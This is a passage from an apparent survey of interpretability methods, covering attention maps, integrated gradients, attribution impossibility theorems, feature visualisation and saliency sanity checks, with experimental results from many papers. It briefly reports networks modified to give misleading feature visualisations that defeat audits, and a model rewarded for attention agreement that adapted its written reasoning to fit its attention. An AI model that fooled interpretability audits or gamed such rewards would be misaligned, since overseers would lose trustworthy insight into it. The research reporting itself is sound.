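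Some of these changes to the attention weights may be impossible in practice. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative set of attention weights only if the model's own comparison of queries and keys could have produced it. This excludes some alternatives, but two positions with the same value vector can have different keys, so attention can still shift between them without changing the head's output.

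*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) discusses a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the first example, both maps become (0.5, 0.5). But the new weights may not add up to 1. If two positions have values 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 each, effective attention changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.6. The output is still 1.5, but the weights add up to 0.9. The paper proposes a different correction that keeps the total at 1.

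The original map is still accurate, since the model did calculate weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But a reader can't conclude from it that the output depended on the first position getting most of the weight.

### A gradient of zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example of a saliency map that misses the only input there is:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

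The function f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would leave x blank, even though increasing x from 0 raised f from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen when a network is already certain that a photograph shows a cat, because a slight change to any one pixel hardly affects the score.

Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a completely black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way. The score of feature i (a pixel, for example) is this average multiplied by the distance that the feature has moved:

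IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the total change in f.

Sundararajan and colleagues had found that experiments couldn't distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network or from side effects of altering the images. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any good method should have:

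- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails here, as the example shows.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
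- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

Many methods satisfy the first five, because the path from the baseline to the input can be curved instead of straight. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients always satisfies the sixth, symmetry. Methods that average over several paths can satisfy all six and still give different results.

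For example, let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, where x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, raises the features one at a time and averages over both orders. In each order, f increases only when the second feature is raised, so that feature gets all the credit, and each feature averages ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

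### What the scores are relative to

The choice of baseline also changes the score. In the first example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 gives x a score of 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. Both scores are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, every black pixel scores zero because it is the same as the baseline, so the fur of a perfectly black cat can never be highlighted, however much the network relies on it.

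*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that no method of this kind is free of such assumptions, and recommends reporting them with every heatmap. Readers could then work out which comparison the colours represent, but not whether it is the one they care about.

Readers can also mistake a score for a fact about the world. Suppose one sensor records a disease signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the signal is 5 and the noise is 3, the readings are 8 and 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scores them 8 and −3. The second reading has no statistical association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give importance to such variables and treats this as a defect. It is a defect if a doctor wants to know which measurements are related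 to the disease, but the score correctly describes the model, which does use the second reading.

### No better than random guessing

An applicant refused a loan might ask whether raising a feature x, such as their credit score, would help. One model of the applicant's chances might output x, and another might output 3x until x reaches 1 and 4 − x after that. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With 0 as the baseline, any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give x a score of 2 in both models at x = 2. But raising x from there increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. The plain gradient gives the correct direction in both cases, with values of 1 and −1.

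*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a general theorem. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method related to Shapley–Shubik.

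The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within the range the user is asking about, which surrounds its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the possible models include ones that have the behavior in question inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet the second assumption.

"Random guessing" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the user wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as x increases. *Sensitivity*, in its statistical sense, is the chance of answering "falls" when it falls, and *specificity* is the chance of answering "rises" when it rises. Both refer to the model for which the user's rule works worst. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem states that any rule based only on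 the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does. In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix how a model behaves near the input, then adjust it further away until the score takes any value they like. Two models with opposite behaviour can then have the same score, and the user has to treat them alike.

This result concerns guarantees, and the scores might still be informative about networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each, to test how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. On tables of data, such as credit applications or measurements of wine, gradients and two other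 local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance.

The image results are less damaging than they seem, because the experimenters changed one pixel at a time, usually by up to a tenth of its range, while a person looking at a heatmap usually wants to know about a whole region.

The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is a plain weighted sum, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. If the user asks only about a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives a reliable answer. A user who can run the model many times can also change the feature and observe the output, as long as there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

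The number of model runs this last approach needs rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark appears, and ask whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, a single pixel would need only about five runs. Testing every combination of changes across a whole photograph would take far too many runs, so the user has to choose a specific question first.

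*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a list of scores can be expected to fail on a complicated model. It proves that scores for single features also fail on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed. For images, this favours scoring regions instead of pixels.

Correlated features cause another problem, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses with a computer-checked proof. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One network may rely on the Celsius column and an equally accurate one on the Fahrenheit column. If a ranking of features by importance is faithful to each network, it must put the two columns in opposite orders, so retraining can change the order. A fixed ranking must either be wrong about one of the networks or leave the columns tied.

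*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found that attribution maps from networks differing only in their random starting point had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect better agreement, but that axiom applies only to networks that give identical outputs for every input. Networks with similar accuracy can work differently, in which case their maps should differ.

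### Two units with the same best input

Feature visualisation looks for the input that a unit responds to most. Suppose two units each receive an input x between 0 and 10. The first responds with x. The second responds with 0 until x reaches 9, and then with 10(x − 9). Both respond most strongly at x = 10, with a value of 10, so their feature visualisations are identical. But at x = 5, the first unit responds with 5 and the second with 0.

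The first unit's response grows as the input looks more like the picture, but the second unit responds only to a near-perfect match. A viewer who inferred the first behavior from the picture would be wrong about the second unit.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what a viewer could deduce even under generous conditions. The viewer sees the inputs with the highest and lowest responses, knows both values exactly, and may use any rule to predict the response to a new input. One rule always works to some extent, which is to guess the midpoint between the two values. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorems concern whether any rule can promise more:

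| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its response? | Can the viewer tell if the response is nearer the highest or lowest value? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, only ever rises or only ever falls, or is convex (never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
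| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a multiple of a single input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule works for every unit of that kind. For a neural network, every rule has some unit with the same picture on which it does no better than guessing the midpoint. Convex units are slightly easier, because the theorem guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range. The two units in the example are both convex, consist of straight pieces and never fall, so the ambiguity remains even under all three restrictions together.

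The result for weighted sums is more surprising. Let x and y be the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

0.1 + 0.9x − 0.1y

0.9 + 0.1x − 0.9y

Both units have their highest response, 1, when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, the first unit responds with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. The picture shows whether making each pixel lighter raises or lowers the response, but not by how much.

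These theorems are also about the worst case. People can sometimes use feature visualisations to predict a unit's responses better than chance, and real units may be easier to predict than the ones in the proofs. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they know of no way for a viewer to tell in advance whether a particular unit is predictable. Showing several strongly activating photographs would not give a guarantee either, because two units can respond identically to all of them but differently to other images.

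### How a network processes the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary trained network, Inception-V1. If an optimised picture of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured the similarity of the activations at each layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between two from different categories.

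In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the pictures scored close to 0, meaning that an optimised picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

One possible explanation is that networks process all unusual images differently, including these pictures. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale using two other collections of photographs, one containing only categories the network had never been trained on. Photographs of the same category in those collections still resembled each other much more than the optimised pictures resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers.

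They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence comes from one network, one method and ten randomly chosen categories, so it supports a narrower conclusion. An optimised picture could also activate different early units because it shows the right feature in a strange setting, such as dozens of cat ears with no cat. This is less likely to explain the mismatch in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects.

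Researchers have also modified networks to produce misleading feature visualisations while processing ordinary photographs almost exactly as before. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these pictures to audit a network that someone else trained, but still recommend using them for exploration, together with other evidence.

### What the regulariser adds

In practice, a regulariser usually affects which input is best. In the one-input example, a penalty of 0.08x² lowers the first unit's best input from 10 to 6.25 but leaves the second unit's at 10. The penalty makes the two units distinguishable, which is useful to someone who knows the formula. But a penalty of 0.1x² would lower the first unit's best input to 5, so a viewer who sees only the result can't tell how much of it is due to the unit rather than the penalty.

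Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this effect in terms of probability. Maximising a(x) − λR(x), the unit's activation minus the penalty, gives the same image as maximising

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as a hidden assumption about which images are likely. For example, if the penalty discourages sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, the picture will be smooth whether or not the unit responds more strongly to smooth images.

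The search also returns the single best image, which may be nothing like a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would ever see it, because typical sequences have about 600 heads.

Zhou and colleagues propose drawing a range of images instead. They start with the distribution of natural images, p(x), and make images more likely if they activate the unit:

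q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose 1% of photographs show fur and activate a unit at 5, while the others leave it at 0. With β = 1, fur would appear in about 60% of the images drawn. Of all distributions with the same average activation, the distribution of drawn images is the closest to that of natural images as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure.

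Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on features of the vision model DINOv3, using an image generator to stand in for p(x). Across 100 random features, their images scored as more natural than those from two older methods on one automatic measure, and about the same as the better of the two on another. Raters also found the meaning of their images clearer. These results show that the images are easier to read, but not that the readings are correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

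In another test, they steered the images towards a fixed text description by different amounts while keeping one feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The resulting images looked very different, so a strong activation does not by itself determine what the picture contains.

Other methods also have recognisable styles. *VITAL* (2025) matches its pictures to the statistics of real images, and some of them look like paintings. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, build pictures from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise. For a unit that detects ladybirds, the small network MobileNet produced several ladybirds side by side, while a vision Transformer produced a more diffuse pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this difference to the fact that MobileNet relies on local detail and the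 Transformer uses the whole image. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because the search for a picture behaves differently in the two networks.

### Why a husky, and compared with what?

Even a faithful heatmap can mislead a viewer who takes it as the answer to a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise questions, such as "Why a husky?", from contrastive ones, such as "Why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?"

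Suppose the dog's body in a photograph adds 5 to both the network's "husky" score and its "Shih Tzu" score, while the blue eyes add 2 to the husky score and nothing to the other. A pointwise heatmap of the husky score is brightest on the body. A contrastive heatmap, based on the difference between the scores, leaves the body blank and highlights only the eyes. The pointwise map is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network tells the breeds apart by their bodies.

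Elisha and colleagues also separate questions about a narrow category from questions about a broad one, such as "Why a dog?" They propose four scores for judging heatmaps that answer these questions. Each score measures how the network's probabilities change as the highlighted pixels are blacked out in stages. Of the ten methods tested, one that combines gradients from several layers generally ranked first.

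They also report that methods explain broad groups better than single categories within a group, but this comparison is shaky because the two tasks use different scoring formulas. An older contrastive measure ranked their leading method only third. They took this as a sign that the measure was flawed, because the method's maps looked focused and contrastive. But a faithfulness test is supposed to check maps that look convincing, so the maps' appearance is a poor reason to reject the measure.

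A heatmap can be ambiguous even when the category isn't in doubt. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a heart recording in which the map highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each beat. The network might be responding to the bump's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it. These can mean different things to a doctor, but the map highlights the same part of the recording for all three. To find out which one matters, someone would have to run the network again after changing one of them separately, such as the height without changing the shape or timing.

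## Experiments on attention maps: does the highlighted part drive the answer?

Two attention maps can highlight different words and still lead to the same output, as in the example with equal value vectors. Since 2019, researchers have tested how often this happens in trained models by changing the attention weights or removing the most heavily weighted parts of the input, then checking whether the answers change.

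### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. These networks read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word that also holds information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer.

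In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a model gives a film review a 1% chance of being positive, and its attention map highlights the word "waste". They kept the word vectors fixed and found other attention weights that highlighted "was" and still produced 1%. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.6 percentage points.

Jain and Wallace ran both tests on several kinds of text, including film reviews, news articles and hospital records. For the shuffling test, they rearranged each text's weights 100 times. In many texts one word had received most of the weight, yet shuffling barely changed the output. For the other test, a program searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon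 divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Many of the substitutes came close to this maximum.

One of the hospital tasks was an exception. When a model predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that the prediction depends on a few words in these summaries that are almost conclusive.

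They also compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, τ was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information between words. The map colours the word "waste", but the vector at that position also contains information about the neighbouring words.

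The experiments show that an answer often doesn't depend on the particular weights in the map, but Jain and Wallace acknowledged that they hadn't shown whether the model would ever produce the substitute weights by itself.

### Erasing from the top down

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. To test this, they set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. If three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, erasing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

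In models that apply attention to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the answer. This may be partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith then erased items in order of weight, starting with the highest, until the answer changed. With a good ranking, the answer should change after few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by the gradient for each weight. The attention ranking usually needed fewer erasures than the random order but more than the gradient ranking. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking did better on at least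 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

The gradient has an advantage here because it measures sensitivity to the same weights that the test erases. Even so, its success shows that smaller sets of items could change the answer, so the answer often didn't depend on the items that attention ranked highest. In models with no mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found.

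### Could a trained model produce the other map?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but objected to their substitute weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for every text. In one dataset, the average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights were bound to produce about the same output.

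Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets, this made almost no difference. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Shuffling the weights on those datasets could hardly have done much harm, so we can learn little about attention in general from the shuffling results there. On the diabetes task, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

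They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. The copies produced similar attention maps for short sentences from film reviews, but their maps for patients without diabetes already differed a lot. This makes it less striking that Jain and Wallace found very different substitute maps for those patients.

Their main experiment trained a whole model, with one set of learned parameters for every text, to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They found such models for the tasks they tried, but the models' maps were less extreme than the ones found separately for each text. So training can produce alternative maps, though not as freely as the earlier search suggested.

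To compare the maps, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On long film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But on a task about types of anaemia, the imitator's weights worked as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). Weights that help a second model do the task may also be a misleading guide to how the first model did it.

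The two sides disagreed partly about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can be one explanation among several, while Jain and Wallace thought a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can help when the goal is a plausible explanation. That conclusion is compatible with Jain and Wallace's warning, which was about faithfulness.

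*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects to the imitation test because an imitator must also copy the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different maps. Attention may be more tightly constrained in those tasks, or the method may just not suit them.

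### From words to image patches

The models in the 2019 papers had one or two attention layers. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have dozens of layers, each with many heads. They divide an image into patches and treat each patch much like a word, so a researcher can lay the attention weights over the picture as a heatmap. To make the heatmap, the researcher has to choose which layers and heads to average and which word of the question or answer to start from.

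These choices affect what the map shows. In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) describe a map for a duck's neck that highlights the wing. They attribute this to the words the model had already generated, and prove that a map taken from an answer word generally depends on the text before that word, even if the image and the word stay the same.

Some bright spots on attention maps have nothing to do with the question. *Hawkeye* (2026) finds that two or three patches with no visible content receive 41% of the attention in a model with 4 billion parameters (learned weights) and 32% in one with 8 billion. In a typical image, one of these patches is the brightest point on the map for nearly every word. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) also finds a consistent bias towards the image border. Removing such patches makes a heatmap look more sensible, but researchers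 still have to test whether the remaining patches influenced the answer.

### The chest X-ray audit

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heatmaps from models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They studied three versions of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters (the base model and two with further training), as well as LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one. They counted a heatmap as faithful only if the model used the image and its attention fell on regions that changed the answer when hidden.

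They first compared the maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities in 637 cases. They also tried boxes in the wrong places to find out how much overlap would arise by chance. The base model's overlap score was lowest for the true boxes, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for boxes of random size and 0.052 for boxes placed far away.

On another 643 images, radiologists had marked the exact pixels. No heatmap from a vision-language model put more than 22% of its total inside the marked area, but that is not as bad as it sounds, because one of the X-ray classifiers used as controls reached only about 21%. The heatmaps did contain a little information about location. The best of the MedGemma heatmaps, which combined attention with gradients, matched the radiologists' masks better than shuffled maps did for eight of ten conditions, on at least one measure.

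Agreement with radiologists can't settle whether a map is faithful, so Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid and covered the 256 patches with grey, one at a time. For each patch they recorded

δ = m(original) − m(patch hidden)

where m is the model's margin in favour of its answer. A large δ means that the answer depended on that patch. They then calculated the rank correlation between δ and attention, which would be 1 if the two put the patches in the same order.

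| Model | Correlation between attention and effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, training limited to a few layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, training across all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL (8-by-8 grid) | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The negative values are statistically reliable but small, meaning that a bright patch was, if anything, slightly less likely to affect the answer than a dark one. The radiologists' boxes contained 14.8% of the measured effect but 8.7% of the attention, so the base model's answers depended on the right anatomy more than its attention map suggested.

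LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding a patch hardly affected it. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so shifts of 0.0001 and 0.0002 count as much as shifts of 0.1 and 0.2. LLaVA-RAD's attention slightly matches the order of tiny effects, which doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what in the X-ray led to the answer.

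Other methods had the same problem as raw attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the comparison using the size of each shift, regardless of direction. For the three MedGemma models, integrated gradients and two methods that build on attention had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28. Integrated gradients did poorly even though it satisfies its axioms. Winsor-CAM had a correlation near zero. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, was also near zero because the models barely responded to its masks.

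The two controls were conventional networks that classify X-rays. Their heatmaps matched the radiologists' masks much better than shuffled maps did, so the scoring can identify a map that highlights the right place. The controls are weaker support for the rest of the audit. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a correlation between heatmap and effect for the classifiers, so it is unknown whether they would have passed the 256-patch test. In another test, which adds or removes pixels in order of importance, one classifier beat a random order by 0.024, and the vision-language models' differences were at most 0.024.

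On a second collection of 300 questions per model, the correlations for the MedGemma models were between +0.053 and +0.061. Sadanandan and Behzadan think the sign depends on the dataset. The simplest explanation is that attention and effect have almost no stable relationship in these models, so the framing of the X-rays or the choice of questions can make the correlation slightly positive or slightly negative. Hiding one patch at a time may also understate the role of attention, because an enlarged heart covers many patches and most of its outline remains visible when one is greyed out.

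CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model, did depend on the right region in one of the two collections. Its attention weights weren't available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the whole area inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random area of the same size. Hiding the box had a much larger effect in the second collection, but not a detectably larger one in the first. A model can therefore use the right part of an image even when there is no attention map to show it, and may do so only for some kinds of image.

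### Needed for the answer, but no sign that it is right

People also read attention maps as a sign of confidence. An answer seems more trustworthy when the heatmap forms one sharp spot on the relevant object than when the colour is scattered. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

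For each answer, they counted the clusters formed by the patches with the most attention and calculated how widely the attention was spread. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation between the number of clusters and whether the answer was correct was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. The correlation between spread and correctness was −0.012. In one example, PaliGemma wrongly answered that a dog was not wearing a collar, even though the model's attention formed a single tight spot.

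Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. The main text doesn't compare this with hiding a random 30%, so some of the loss may have occurred whichever patches were hidden. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that turning off the 20 attention heads that contributed most to processing the image reduced the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66%. But turning off a head removes everything it contributes, not just the weights that appear in a map.

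The correlation and the masking result are consistent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and its heatmap is equally sharp every time. Hiding the brightest patches reduces the number of correct answers to 60. The model needed those patches, but the map's sharpness doesn't distinguish the 70 correct answers from the 30 wrong ones, because it was the same for all 100. Attention affects which information reaches the later layers, but those layers can still process it incorrectly.

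*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers of several vision-language models concentrated attention on the relevant evidence even when the final answer was wrong. Making that evidence more prominent in the input improved the answers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found something similar in text, using a model told not to use a certain word. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention whether the model obeyed or not. The forbidden word received 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it didn't.

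In the study by Mann and colleagues, attention carried some information about whether an answer was correct, but not in a form that a viewer could see. They trained a program on attention from all 32 layers of a model to separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it would rank the right one higher about 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler program that used the model's internal activations at a single layer reached 95.6% for LLaVA. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), presents the failure of attention as already established by earlier work, and the comparison across models and layers as its own contribution.

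### Moving attention in text models

A more direct test is to increase the attention on certain words and see whether the model benefits. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this on language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They chose articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which may help a model keep track of earlier text. Before the softmax step, they added a fixed bonus to the score of each such position:

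weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)

Here QKᵀ/√d is the usual score and B is the bonus, which is zero for other words. With the largest bonus, attention on the chosen positions rose by 16% to 24%.

GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model did not improve significantly. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model improved over short distances and got worse over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds. They also confirmed the increase in attention only for words five positions back, so they can't be sure that the bonus increased attention over the longer distances where they looked for a benefit.

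Inserting new commas between clauses did help some models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these marks contribute through the information the model computes at their positions, and that extra attention to existing marks adds little. This is plausible, but their comparison inserted random words at random places, so the benefit may come partly from the commas' placement.

Another of their arguments doesn't hold up. They write that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, and cite LLaMA and OPT as the best evidence. At a distance of 80 positions, attention had fallen by 90% in the smaller LLaMA model and 82% in OPT. LLaMA picked out the right fact in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84%. The model whose attention faded more did worse, as one would expect if fading mattered. Better evidence for their claim is that both models retrieved facts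 more successfully as the distance grew, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

The experiment also raised attention in every layer and head at once, so we can learn little from it about heads with a specific job, such as the induction heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence.

### Where the maps were informative

Results vary by task, even within one model. *AnswerMap* (2026) greys out the eighth of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and counts how many correct answers change. For questions about text in photographs, greying out the patches ranked highest by attention from the best layer of a 4-billion-parameter model changed 18.8% of answers, compared with 8.2% for random patches. For questions about objects and their relations, it changed 3.0%, compared with 4.5% for random patches. The attention map identified useful regions in the reading task but did no better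 than chance in the other.

Model size also mattered. In the same paper's pointing test, where models had to point at an object, the 4-billion-parameter model's attention map ranked the chosen spot above a random one only 38% of the time, compared with 63% for the 8-billion-parameter version. *AnswerMap* promotes a rival kind of heatmap, which did better on both tests, so its choice of tests may put attention at a disadvantage. It also cites a 2026 study by Xurui Song and colleagues, who found that the faithfulness of attention in vision-language models varies by input. Often no single highlighted region was necessary for the answer, so attention maps would appear to fail any test that hides one region at a time.

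The clearest evidence that highlighted regions drive the answer comes from models designed or trained to depend on them. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component that selects parts of the image. Hiding the parts with the most attention reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random parts reduced it only to 77.7%. *NAS-PO* (2026) uses a training method that ties answers more closely to the most attended patches. Its test compares how often answers change when the top 15% of patches are hidden and when the bottom 15% are hidden. The difference between the two rates was 0.31, compared with 0.13 after a standard training method.

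A model trained to make its attention and words agree can also do so in an unhelpful way, by changing its words to fit its attention. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* rewards a model for attending to the objects its written reasoning mentions. The model's accuracy improved, but it mainly adapted its text to its attention, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions, which are easier for an existing attention pattern to match.

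Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly small models with public weights. The vision-language models in the X-ray audit and the reliability study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, but outsiders can't run these tests on closed ones, because an attention map requires the model's weights. *AnswerMap* produced its own heatmaps for the closed model GPT-6-sol, because its method needs only the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no".

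## Experiments on saliency maps: randomised networks, deletion and localisation

A saliency map is supposed to depend on the network it explains, so erasing what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some of the maps hardly changed.

### Randomising the network from the top down

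Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They drew a saliency map for a photograph, put random numbers in place of the weights in the top layer, which produces the final scores, and drew the map again. They then randomised the layers below, block by block, until none of the learned weights remained. At each of the 17 stages they measured how similar the new map was to the original. In another version they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others alone.

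Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer by weighting each of that layer's channels by its average gradient. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because they gave nearly the same picture even when the whole network was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map.

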